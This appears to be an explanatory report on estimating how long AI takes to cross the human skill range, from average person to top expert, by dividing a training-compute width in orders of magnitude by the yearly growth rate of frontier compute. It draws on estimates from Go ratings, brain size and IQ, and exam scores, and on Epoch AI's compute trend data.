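# How long AI takes to pass from average human to top expert: converting training compute into years

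## What the conversion measures and what it needs

AI systems usually start out worse than the average person at a skill such as chess or translation, and some eventually become better than anyone alive. Forecasters want to know how many years an AI takes to go from matching the average person to matching the best. One way to estimate this uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a fairly steady factor each year. If training an AI to the level of a top expert takes, say, a hundred times more compute than training one to the level of an average person, the estimate is the number of years the largest runs take to grow a hundredfold at that rate.

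The answer bears on a well-known picture by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he drew a scale of intelligence with the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end and a long line continuing to the right. If minds are spaced like that, an AI moving up the scale might pass from village idiot to Einstein almost at once, and people would get little warning. But the picture shows only the distance between them, and the time also depends on how fast AI improves.

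### Training compute and its logarithm

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed. Training compute totals are so large, and grow so quickly, that people count them in powers of ten. Each factor of ten is one order of magnitude (OOM). According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown about ten-thousandfold, or 4 OOMs, since 2020.

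A good reason to count compute in factors of ten is that performance tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase brings roughly the same improvement from any starting point. A chess program, for example, looks ahead through possible moves, and the number of positions multiplies with every turn. If each player had ten options per turn, looking four turns ahead would mean 10,000 positions and looking six turns ahead would mean 1,000,000, so the two extra turns would take a hundred times the work.

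Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gathered records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a period when the computing power they used grew about 100 million times. Each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 242 points in Elo, the rating scale for chess players. In Go, the gain was 246 points. Computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength in chess, but only 49% in Go. They also found that computing power had to grow exponentially to produce linear improvements in weather forecasting and protein folding, though the protein result rests on five data points. These findings concern the computing power programs use while playing or forecasting, not training compute, so they support the general pattern but give no widths for trained models.

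For trained language models there is more direct evidence. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into a single capability number per model, without building in any assumption about compute. They then looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within a family the training recipe stays the same and mainly the scale changes, and capability C appeared to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

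C = k ln F + b

Here k is the gain from scale and b is the quality of the algorithms. The average k of 0.168 means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. On the same scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so covering that gap with compute alone, at fixed algorithms, would take about 2.7 orders of magnitude more compute. This estimate is uncertain because each family has only four models and k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 between families, which would put the gap anywhere from 2.3 to 3.8 orders of magnitude. A single score per model also hides differences between skills, since some models are better at code and worse at images than their overall score suggests.

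Test scores cannot keep rising in a straight line, because they stop at 100%. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied thousands of models to find what score the best few per cent reach for a given amount of pre-training compute (the compute used in the main, first stage of training). They found an S-shaped curve in log compute, nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again near a ceiling. This is consistent with capability being linear in log compute, because Ho and colleagues model a test score as an S-curve in capability. An OOM may therefore move a score a great deal in the middle of its range and hardly at all near the top, even while the underlying ability keeps rising at the same pace.

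Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a curve fitted to older models still held for newer ones. It held to within about two percentage points on four of six benchmarks, but on hard competition mathematics newer models kept scoring above the curve at the same compute. Compute therefore predicts performance well only when training methods are held fixed, and anyone estimating how many orders of magnitude more compute a skill needs has to state which algorithms they assume.

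### From a distance to a time

The calculation first needs two endpoints. The human range is the span of performance at a skill from an average human to a top expert, unless otherwise stated. The compute width, W, is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of extra training compute that an AI at the top of the range needs over an AI at the bottom, with the same algorithms. If the bottom takes 10²² FLOP and the top takes 10²⁴, the width is 2 OOMs. A skill that takes 10²⁴ FLOP at the bottom and 10²⁶ at the top has the same width, although it takes a hundred times as much compute at each end.

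Speed depends on the growth rate, which is the yearly increase in the compute of the largest training runs, written as a factor, G, or in OOMs a year, g. The crossing time, T, is the number of calendar years between the first AI at the bottom of the range and the first at the top.

Suppose the largest runs have just reached the compute that the bottom requires. After T years they are larger by a factor of G multiplied by itself T times. They reach the top when that factor equals 10 to the power W. Taking logarithms on both sides gives T × log₁₀ G = W, and since log₁₀ G is simply g,

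T = W / g

This derivation doesn't require performance to rise in a straight line between the endpoints. T would be the same if an AI made most of its progress in the last few months. The logarithmic relation matters when estimating W from a slope or predicting how well an AI will perform at the halfway point.

The base-ten logarithm of a yearly growth factor gives the growth in OOMs a year. Growth of 4x a year is 0.60 OOMs, 4.5x is 0.65 and 5x is 0.70. Epoch AI recommends 4x to 5x a year as a summary of the recent trend for notable and frontier models. A doubling time can also be converted, since one doubling is 0.30 OOMs. Compute that doubles every 5.2 months doubles 2.3 times a year, which is 0.7 OOMs. Epoch AI lists the growth rate for frontier language models in all three forms (5x a year, 0.7 OOMs a year and a doubling time of 5.2 months).

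If the growth rate changes during the crossing, plain division no longer works, and one has to add up the progress made at each moment until it equals the width:

∫ g(t) dt = W, with the integral running from t = 0 to t = T

With a constant g, the left side is g × T and the equation reduces to the simple formula. When g varies, dividing the width by an average growth rate gives the right time only if the rate is averaged over years. For example, suppose the width is 2 OOMs and compute grows at 0.65 OOMs a year over the first OOM and 0.30 over the second. The first OOM takes 1.54 years and the second takes 3.33, or about 4.9 in all. Dividing by the simple average of the two rates, 0.475, gives only 4.2 years, because that average weights both rates equally even though AI spends more time at the slower one.

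### Where the method comes from

The method comes from Tom Davidson's study of AI "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from useful to transformative. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, summarised his work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He built on Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra that used comparisons with biological systems and trends in machine learning to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI able to do virtually all cognitive work. Davidson added an estimate for a weaker AI, then divided the distance between the two by the speed of crossing it to get the time between them. The weaker AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and the stronger one could automate all of them, so his endpoints were much broader than a single skill.

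He measured the distance in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year (he used 2020). If algorithms have become twice as efficient, each operation counts double. Effective compute is the product of the money a developer spends on a training run, the operations each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms. Its growth rate is therefore the sum of their growth rates.

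Growth rates add exactly only if they are continuous. In *Takeoff speeds report*, the first of the full report's detailed parts, Davidson adds growth rates of 30%, 40% and 40% to get 110%, and calculates that crossing a gap of 6 OOMs would take 13 years. This treats 110% as a continuous rate, which means growth by a factor of e to the power 1.1 each year, or 3x (0.48 OOMs). A reader who took it as an ordinary annual increase would get 2.1x a year (0.32 OOMs) and a crossing time of almost 19 years. Stating every rate in OOMs a year avoids this confusion, because those rates also add.

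Davidson also applied the method to a growth rate that changes over time. In a simple version where AI doesn't help build AI, he expected effective compute to grow by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first and about 0.4 later, averaging roughly 0.5, so a gap of 4 OOMs would take about 8 years. When he let AI speed up research as it improved, the growth rate depended on how much of the gap had been crossed, so he simulated the growth in small steps instead of dividing the gap by an average rate.

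For a single skill, the simplest calculation counts only physical compute in the growth rate. It overstates the time because it leaves out better algorithms, which in practice cover part of the distance. It also assumes, as Davidson's framework does, that each endpoint corresponds to a definite amount of training compute. Davidson acknowledges that his model treats compute and software as the inputs to AI and leaves out data, and that it assumes developers reach the endpoint by improving and scaling up present methods. If no amount of scaling would produce a skill, or the training data for it do not exist, W has no value and the calculation cannot be done. The growth rate also assumes that developers use frontier-size training runs for the skill in question.

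### Calendar time, training time and compute

A "fast" crossing can mean different things. Suppose a Go program learns from scratch in a single training run, playing like an average club member on Monday and beating the world champion on Thursday. The training time between those levels is three days. The crossing time may still be twenty years, because it starts when any program first reaches club level, and another team may have built that program two decades earlier. The compute used between Monday and Thursday doesn't give the width either, since a developer who wanted only a club player would probably have trained a smaller model with less compute.

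Training time affects the growth rate of compute, because a longer run on the same chips performs more operations. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020, which adds roughly 0.15 OOMs a year to compute. It also argues on economic grounds that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. This puts a practical limit of less than a year on the length of a run, but not on a crossing time.

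Compute and calendar time come apart just as easily. A narrow width is quick to cross only if somebody keeps adding compute. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power of chess programs grew by 38% a year on average, and that of Go programs doubled yearly after 1990. Those figures again describe computing power during play, but as growth rates they show what slower growth does to the same 2 OOMs:

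| Yearly growth in compute | OOMs a year | Years to cross 2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.38x (as in chess programs) | 0.14 | 14.3 |
| 2x (as in Go programs) | 0.30 | 6.6 |
| 4x | 0.60 | 3.3 |
| 4.5x | 0.65 | 3.1 |
| 5x | 0.70 | 2.9 |

At the chess rate, crossing a width of 3 OOMs would take more than 21 years. If compute didn't grow, AI would never finish crossing it unless algorithms improved. So even if Yudkowsky's village idiot and Einstein are close together on the scale of possible minds, AI could take decades to get from one to the other.

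The standard example is the row for 4.5x, where AI crosses an illustrative skill 2 OOMs wide in 3.1 years. The rest of the report covers the widths of real skills, the choice of growth rate, and dividing width by growth rate, with an allowance for one-off jumps in spending. It then corrects, one at a time, for better algorithms, a slowdown in compute growth after 2030, AI that speeds up AI research, and skills made up of many tasks. Finally, it dates some crossings that have already happened, compares them with the predictions, and returns to the village idiot and Einstein.

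## Choosing a compute width

### Which people mark the ends

An average adult, an average professional, the best person in a field today and the best person who ever lived could all serve as endpoints for the human range. These people are far apart in most skills, so the choice of endpoints can change the answer more than any later step of the calculation. If performance rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, halving the distance between the endpoints halves both the compute width and the crossing time.

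Standard deviations (SDs) put these people on a common scale. An SD is a unit of spread in ability. If ability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), someone 1 SD above the median is at the 84th percentile. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, works out in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* what each further SD means in a profession of 2 million people:

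| SDs above the median | Approximate rank among 2 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 63 |
| 5 | just above the best |

The best person in the field is therefore about 5 SDs above the median professional. The range inside a leading AI company is narrower because it hires selectively. Greenblatt supposes that the company's median employee might be 1.5 SDs above the field's median and its best few researchers 4.5 SDs above, a gap of 3 SDs.

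This difference matters for forecasts that define milestones by the human range. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate AI research and what happens next, uses two such milestones. A superintelligent AI researcher leads the top human researcher at an AI project by twice the gap between that person and the project's median researcher. An AI that is superintelligent in general leads the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional. On Greenblatt's figures, the first would need a lead of 6 SDs and the second a lead of 10 SDs.

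The bottom of the range is harder to place because most people never learn most skills. Nearly every adult in a rich country can read, so the average adult has had years of practice. But the average adult has never played Go or written a program. An AI could match that person at Go while barely managing legal moves, so a range that starts there includes everything a student learns in the first few years, which a range starting at the average practitioner leaves out.

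It is also unclear how far an average practitioner is from the best. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes large differences in people's performance on cognitive tasks, which it says suggest that the range from mediocre to genius is many times larger than the range below mediocre. It cautions that such differences may not be common and may come more from learning than from general ability. We can also infer little about compute from these differences. A salesperson who sells ten times as much as a colleague may have only slightly better judgement, and the sales figures don't show how much more training an AI would need to close the gap.

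### Widths from Go ratings

Go gives the most direct estimate, because a single rating scale covers both people and programs. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* puts the best human player at about 3,800 Elo and an intermediate amateur about 2,800 points lower. That gap is very large, since under the standard Elo formula a lead of only 400 points means the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores.

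Davidson then looked at AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind trained entirely through games against itself. Each doubling of its training compute added roughly 300 to 700 Elo. At that rate, gaining 2,800 Elo takes between 4 and 9 doublings, a width of about 1.2 to 2.8 OOMs, which Davidson rounds to 1 to 3.

He was mainly interested in when AI becomes economically useful, so he also tried starting at the level where somebody might pay for the skill. Professional Go ratings begin at around 2,700 Elo. Starting a little below that, at 2,400, leaves a range of 1,400 points and a width of 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs. Moving the starting point halved the width, even though both calculations use the same evidence about AlphaGo Zero.

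The Elo gain per doubling of compute is the least certain number here. Greenblatt looked at the curve from one AlphaGo Zero training run, where the rating climbed from 2,400 to 4,000 between hour 15 and hour 40. He puts 2,400 at around the thousandth-best human and 4,000 somewhat above the best. Total compute used grew a little under threefold over that stretch, or about 0.4 OOMs, so each doubling added more than 1,100 Elo, far above Davidson's 300 to 700.

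Greenblatt gives two reasons to distrust the faster figure. Developers often make smaller adjustments to a model as training goes on, which can make progress late in a run look quick. The model may also be too large for the weaker rating. If a smaller model could have reached 2,400 Elo with less compute, the long run overstates the compute needed to reach the bottom of the range and makes the width look too small. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for much longer seems to have needed more compute to reach both ratings, which suggests that model size matters a good deal. The right comparison would be between the run that reaches the bottom with the least compute and the run that reaches the top with the least compute, but Greenblatt had no figures for such a pair.

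AlphaGo Zero also searches through possible moves while it plays, so its strength doesn't come only from training compute. Greenblatt thinks that without this search the gains might be closer to 1 SD per OOM, rather than the roughly 4 that the single run implies. Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 246 Elo per OOM of computing power used during play, and at that rate 2,800 Elo would take more than 11 OOMs. Davidson's figure of 1 to 3 OOMs applies only to training compute, and only to a program that, like AlphaGo Zero, both learns from its own games and searches during play.

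### Widths from brain size and IQ

IQ is meant to measure something more general than a Go rating, which covers only one game. We can convert a difference in IQ into a compute width using a rough analogy that treats a larger brain as a larger AI model. If larger brains are associated with higher IQ, we can use the size of that effect to estimate how much larger a model would have to be for a given IQ gain, and then how much more training compute it would need.

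Davidson spent a few hours with studies of brain volume and IQ and concluded that 10% more volume might add about 4.5 IQ points. He assumes that a brain's computing power is proportional to its volume, and that making an AI model 10% larger helps it as much as 10% more computing power helps a brain. Growing tenfold takes about 24 successive increases of 10%, so a model ten times larger gains

24.2 × 4.5 ≈ 110 IQ points

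Doubling a language model's size doubles the compute needed to process each piece of data. Under the widely used Chinchilla scaling rule, it also doubles the amount of data the model should be trained on. Training compute therefore rises with the square of model size. A model ten times larger takes a hundred times the compute (2 OOMs), so 2 OOMs add 110 points and 1 OOM adds about 55.

Davidson applied this to a gap from IQ 45 to IQ 155, to match his broad endpoints of 20% and all of cognitive tasks. The range from an average person to a top expert is narrower. From an average IQ of 100 to a very high one of 160, the width is

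W = 60 / 55 ≈ 1.1 OOMs

One SD of IQ is 15 points, so an IQ of 160 is 4 SDs above the median, which about one person in 30,000 reaches. Defining the top as the best of 2 million people, at 5 SDs, raises the IQ to 175 and the width to 1.4 OOMs.

The width depends most on the assumption that training compute rises with the square of brain size. People with larger brains don't get more data from experience than other people do. If training compute should therefore rise only in proportion to brain size, the 60-point width falls to about 0.55 OOMs. Davidson also found signs that larger human brains have fewer neurons per unit of volume. Correcting for that would raise the gain to about 5.8 points for each 10% increase in computing power and reduce the 60-point width to 0.9 OOMs. He left the correction out to be cautious and warned that he might have made a mistake in it.

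Greenblatt did a similar calculation with slightly different numbers. He takes 1 SD of brain size to be about 12% of volume and to correspond to 0.3 SDs of IQ, which is again 4.5 points. Depending on how compute scales with brain size, he gets 2 to 6 SDs of IQ per OOM. A gap of 60 points, or 4 SDs, would then be 0.7 to 2 OOMs wide.

The correlation between brain size and IQ may also overstate the effect of size alone. Greenblatt points out that ageing shrinks the brain and also lowers IQ in other ways, and that people with fewer harmful mutations may have brains that are both larger and better built. If these shared causes explain part of the correlation, extra size alone adds fewer IQ points and the true width is larger. The calculation also extrapolates far beyond the data. On Davidson's figures, a gain of 60 points requires a brain about 3.5 times the normal volume, but nobody with an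 IQ of 160 has a brain that large. Almost all of the difference between an average person and a brilliant one must therefore come from something other than size.

Davidson's comparison with chimpanzees raises a similar doubt. Human brains have perhaps three times the computing power of chimpanzee brains, and he allows for another factor of three because humans may also run better "software". He estimates a gap of 1 to 2 OOMs in training compute. That is about the same as the gap between an average person and a very clever one, which is hard to believe if these compute gaps are supposed to track ability. Either humans vary more than they seem to, or brain volume is a poor proxy for what makes minds differ in ability.

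### A model that counts neurons

Brain size explains little of the variation in human intelligence. To try to address this, tickybob (2025) asks in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, how much neuron counts would have to vary if they alone produced all of that variation.

The number of neurons in the human cortex has an SD of 10 to 17% of the average, depending on the source. Differences in brain volume, which track neuron counts fairly well, account for only 5 to 15% of the variance in intelligence test scores. If the share is 5%, the low end, the correlation between size and score is the square root of 0.05, or 0.224. Neuron counts would then have to vary 1/0.224, or 4.47, times as much as they do to produce the full spread of scores on their own. Multiplying the high-end SD of 17% by 4.47 gives an "effective" SD of 76%.

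The most intelligent of 10 billion people would be about 6.5 SDs above the median, again assuming a normal distribution. That person's effective neuron count would be

1 + 0.76 × 6.5 ≈ 6 times the median

Squaring this, as for a language model, gives 36 times the training compute, or about 1.5 OOMs. The width is still small, even though it covers a much larger range of ability than the IQ calculation, from the median human to what tickybob calls a world-historical genius.

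tickybob says that the conclusion doesn't depend much on the 5% figure. That holds within the model. Using 15% of the variance instead brings the width to 1.2 OOMs, and also using the low estimate of 10% for the SD of neuron counts brings it to about 0.9.

The shape of the distribution matters much more. In a comment on the post, niplav suggested that intelligence might be the product of several factors, such as the number of synapses per neuron and the speed of chemical signalling, so that a serious fault in any one would ruin the whole. Multiplied factors tend to produce a distribution with a long upper tail, which would put the best minds much further from the median. If each SD multiplied the effective neuron count by 1.76, instead of adding 76% of the median, then 6.5 SDs would multiply it by about 39 and the width would be 3.2 OOMs.

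tickybob replied that intelligence test scores do look normal, which counts against multiplication, and that the genetic evidence also points to many small effects that add up. But as another reader, Mo Putera, pointed out, test publishers deliberately rescale raw results to have an average of 100 and an SD of 15. A bell curve of IQ scores therefore can't settle how the underlying ability is spread. The version that adds also breaks down at the lower end, because anyone more than 1.3 SDs below the median, nearly a tenth of humanity, would have fewer than zero effective neurons.

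Raphael Roche raised a different objection. A language model can have the same number of artificial neurons before and after training, while its ability goes from nothing to very high. People likewise have most of their neurons at birth, and Roche thinks they differ in ability mainly because of how their neurons connect, which depends on both genes and experience. This doesn't quite refute tickybob's model, which converts the effect of better connections into an equivalent number of neurons. But the conversion relies on a weak correlation to estimate how much ability extra neurons add. If they add less than the correlation suggests, each unit of ability corresponds to more neurons, and the compute width grows.

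All the brain-based widths leave out practice. Two people with the same IQ can be hundreds of Elo points apart at Go because one has studied it for ten years. An AI does that studying during training, which uses compute. An IQ width is therefore most useful for comparing people with similar experience, and it probably understates the distance from an average adult to a top expert in a skill that takes years to learn.

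### Widths from language models and exams

Measurements on AI systems avoid the analogy with brains. Davidson compared GPT-2 with GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models that he puts about 2.5 OOMs apart after allowing for better algorithms. He guessed that two more improvements of that size, or about 5 OOMs, would take an AI from doing 20% of language tasks to doing all of them. He then reduced this to 4 OOMs because developers had since learned to use training compute more efficiently. He admits that people may not notice differences between systems much less intelligent than themselves, so their impression of how much GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 is a weak basis for a width.

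Greenblatt used exams that people also take. An exam percentile can be turned into SDs with the normal distribution, so that going from the 50th percentile to the 84th is 1 SD and going from the 84th to the 98th is about another. He did this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and took the difference:

| Exam | Gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| SAT reading and mathematics (US college admission) | 0.5 SDs |
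| GRE quantitative (graduate school admission) | 1.0 SDs |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 1.2 SDs |
| GRE verbal | 1.4 SDs |
| AP calculus (advanced high-school course) | 1.9 SDs |

The average gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs more, so the gain is roughly 1 SD per OOM. Because effective compute already accounts for better algorithms, this figure can serve as a width at fixed algorithms.

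Greenblatt got a similar answer from contests. OpenAI's models o1-preview, o1 and o3 were each about 1 SD better than the one before on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt thinks the step from o1-preview to o1 was probably about as large. However, he is counting the compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and is rewarded for correct answers. These models had already been through a long first stage of training. If the compute for that stage stayed the same, total training compute rose less than tenfold at each step, so an OOM of total compute would correspond to more than 1 SD.

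The best person in a profession of 2 million is 5 SDs above the median, so a rate of 1 SD per OOM gives a width of 5 OOMs. Greenblatt prefers a rate of about 1.2 SDs per OOM, with "huge error bars", which gives a width of 4.2 OOMs. He arrived at this rate while considering what would happen after AI takes over AI research, and in his scenario each OOM also triples the number of copies of the AI and makes it 25% faster. The best few employees at an AI company are 3 SDs above the median employee there, so the same two rates give a width of 2.5 to 3 OOMs.

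The estimated width varies by a factor of almost four depending on the exam. If GPT-4 had 1 OOM more effective compute, calculus implies 1.9 SDs per OOM and a 5 SD width of 2.6 OOMs, while the SAT implies 0.5 SDs per OOM and a width of 10 OOMs. Some of this difference arises because scores near the maximum leave a better model little room to score higher. An SD among teenagers taking the SAT is also a different amount of ability from an SD among working engineers, and Greenblatt acknowledges that he uses one to estimate the other. Human percentiles may also be a poor measure of an AI's ability, which matters when dating observed crossings.

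For the same range, up to the best of 2 million people, the language-model figures give a width of 4 to 5 OOMs, about three times the 1.4 OOMs from brain size. Greenblatt puts more weight on the language models because they show how AI has responded to compute. He raises his estimate a little because of the brain comparison, and expects returns to move closer to those of the human brain as AI becomes much more capable than people. For an AI that is still crossing the human range, there is a good case for using the language-model figure. Using the brain figure means assuming that an AI benefits from extra size as much as a person does, and the exam results suggest that these models didn't.

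### Slower progress near the top

If an AI gains a constant number of SDs per OOM, it overtakes the last few hundred experts very quickly, because very few people are at the far end of a bell curve. In Greenblatt's profession, going from 1 to 2 SDs above the median moves someone from rank 300,000 to rank 50,000, a factor of 6. Going from 3 to 4 SDs moves them from 2,700 to 63, a factor of more than 40.

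Judging from how long AI has historically taken to cross the human range, Greenblatt expects slower progress near the top than SDs predict. He proposes instead that once an AI is in roughly the top quarter of the profession, each OOM of effective compute improves its rank by a factor of 20. An AI that ranks 2,000th would rank 100th after one more OOM and 5th after another.

The models differ in how the share of people who are still better than the AI shrinks as compute grows. If x is the number of OOMs and a is a constant, the share is roughly

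10^(−a·x) in the rank model

10^(−(a·x)²) in the SD model

In a normal distribution, each further SD cuts the share of people above that level by a larger factor. Going from 100th to 1st in a profession of 2 million therefore takes a gain of only about 1 SD, which is 0.8 OOMs of compute at 1.2 SDs per OOM. The rank model, at a factor of 20 in rank per OOM, gives 1.5 OOMs. From the edge of the top quarter to the very best, the SD model gives 3.5 OOMs and the rank model 4.4. Most of that difference is near the top, so for a forecaster timing the rise from "very good" to "best", using the rank model instead of the SD model nearly doubles the answer.

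Greenblatt still prefers SDs overall, because he thinks the rank model is too slow once AI has passed the best human. He believes the best Go program that developers could build today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and steady improvement in rank would take too long to reach that level. Within the human range, his case for ranks depends on past crossing times. These make the rank model plausible, but a prediction built on it is therefore not fully independent of the historical record, so agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than it seems.

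### Picking a number

Davidson considered both Go and brain size low-end estimates for his own question, which covered all cognitive work, because AI is far better at some tasks than at others. He points out that someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers in their head, yet calculators have done it for decades. He settled on about 4 OOMs for going from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them and said he wouldn't be surprised by 1 or 8. The extra width for a broad skill has to be calculated separately.

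Go is the best guide for a single skill that a developer trains an AI to perform, because Go ratings compare people and programs directly. The standard example of 2 OOMs is in the middle of Davidson's range for Go. For professional ability in a general-purpose language model, 4 to 5 OOMs has better support than 2, and would at least double the crossing time at the same growth rate. The brain-based widths are mainly a reminder that the width could be small. The table lists each estimate with its endpoints, because the estimates mean little without them.

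| Endpoints | Width (OOMs) | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate amateur to world's best at Go | 1 to 3 | Elo gained per doubling of AlphaGo Zero's training compute | Gain per doubling is uncertain, and the program also searches during play |
| Just below professional to world's best at Go | 0.5 to 1.5 | Same | Leaves out half of the amateur-to-best distance |
| IQ 100 to IQ 160 | 1.1 (0.55 if compute rises only in step with size) | Brain volume and IQ | Relies on a correlation and extends it to brains that no human has |
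| Median human to best of 10 billion | 1.5 (3.2 if factors multiply) | tickybob's neuron counts | Depends on an unknown distribution of ability |
| Median to best few at an AI company | 2.5 to 3 | SDs per OOM from exams and contests | Positions of the employees are guesses |
| Median to best in a profession of 2 million | 4 to 5 | Same | Exams disagree, and their takers differ from professionals |
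| Top quarter to best in a profession of 2 million | 4.4 | Twentyfold gain in rank per OOM | The factor of 20 is speculative and draws on past crossing times |

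## Choosing a growth rate for frontier training compute

The standard example uses a growth rate of 4.5x a year, from the middle of the range Epoch AI recommends. Epoch AI gets that range by fitting a line through compute estimates for hundreds of training runs.

### How Epoch AI estimates one run

Some developers publish the compute they used. When they don't, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations. A methods page, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, explains the rule. Passing one piece of data through a neural network takes about two operations for each connection, a multiplication and an addition. Training also has to work backwards through the network to adjust the connections, which takes twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per connection for each piece of data:

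C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of connections (parameters) and D is the number of pieces of data the model processes, counting repeats. Training a language model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens (word fragments) takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If the size of the model or its data is unknown, Epoch AI works from the hardware. It multiplies the time the chips ran by their top speed and by utilisation, the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, which is typically 30 to 50% in large runs. OpenAI reported that its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. A V100 can do 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation:

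2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

For secretive developers, Epoch AI sometimes has only benchmark scores from which to estimate training compute. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to infer compute from a score. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. These estimates can't help measure a compute width, because they already depend on an assumed relation between compute and performance.

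Epoch AI treats its best estimates of training compute as accurate to within a factor of 3 and its most speculative ones to within a factor of 31. The GPT-4 estimate is among the speculative ones because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch AI also counts every operation equally, although chips can do low-precision arithmetic faster than high-precision. Some of the measured growth therefore comes from developers switching to faster, lower-precision operations.

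### From single runs to a trend

To find the growth rate, Epoch AI plots the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and fits a straight line:

log₁₀ C = a + g × t

The slope g is the growth rate in OOMs a year. To see how much g depends on which models are in the data, Epoch AI draws random samples from its list, with repeats allowed, and refits the line to each one.

A large error in one model's compute estimate has little effect on the slope if other estimates have errors in the opposite direction. An error shared by all recent estimates is more serious. If every estimate for 2024 were three times too high and those for 2018 were correct, the growth rate measured between those years would be 0.08 OOMs a year too high.

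In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI fitted lines to several overlapping groups of models released up to May 2024. "Notable" models were highly cited, widely used, historically important or the best on a recognised benchmark. "Frontier" models were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.

| Models | Period begins | Growth a year (90% interval) | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 | 4.1x (3.7 to 4.6) | 0.61 |
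| Frontier models | 2010 | 5.3x (4.9 to 5.7) | 0.72 |
| Frontier models, recent | about 2018 | 4.2x (3.6 to 4.9) | 0.62 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5x (7.4 to 12.2) | 0.98 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 | 5.0x (3.1 to 7.3) | 0.70 |
| OpenAI's largest | August 2017 | 5.3x (2.5 to 10.2) | 0.72 |
| Google DeepMind's largest | July 2012 | 4.9x (3.8 to 6.1) | 0.69 |
| Meta AI's largest | July 2015 | 7.1x (4.8 to 10.1) | 0.85 |

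Most of the eight rates are close to 4x or 5x, but the groups overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate measurements would be. GPT-4 belongs to six of the groups. The 9.5x rate for notable language models is probably temporary, because language models started out far smaller than the largest AI systems and their growth slowed once they caught up around 2020.

Growth at the frontier as a whole also seems to have slowed around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early developers could scale up quickly because their experiments used much less compute than was available, whereas runs above about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. The recent rate also depends on whether it includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go programs that used exceptional amounts of compute for their time, mostly to simulate games. Epoch AI left them out. Including them lowers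 the rate from 4.2x to 3.3x a year, which would lengthen the time to cross 2 OOMs from 3.2 years to 3.9.

Epoch AI also checked the trend against particular models. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Had training compute grown 4x a year from there, it would have reached 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. At 5x a year, it would have reached 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. Its estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, is also between the 4x and 5x projections for that date. However, a forecaster with only the data from before GPT-3 would have had to choose between yearly growth of 3.2x, the rate for notable models, and 6.9x, the rate for frontier models.

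Later estimates from Epoch AI are similar. *Data on AI Models* gave 4.4x a year for notable models in September 2025, and *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used 4.6x for its projections. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI now gives roughly 5x, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Growing by 2 OOMs takes 3.3 years at 4x and 2.6 years at 6x. The interval covers uncertainty about the past average rate, and growth over the next few years could easily fall outside it.

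### Where the growth comes from

A training run can use more compute because the developer uses more chips, runs them for longer or buys faster ones. Epoch AI estimated how much each contributed among the ten largest models since 2018. The three rates multiply together, so each one's share of the growth comes from its logarithm:

| Source of growth | Growth a year | OOMs a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
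| More chips | 1.69x | 0.23 | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53x | 0.18 | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41x | 0.15 | about 27% |

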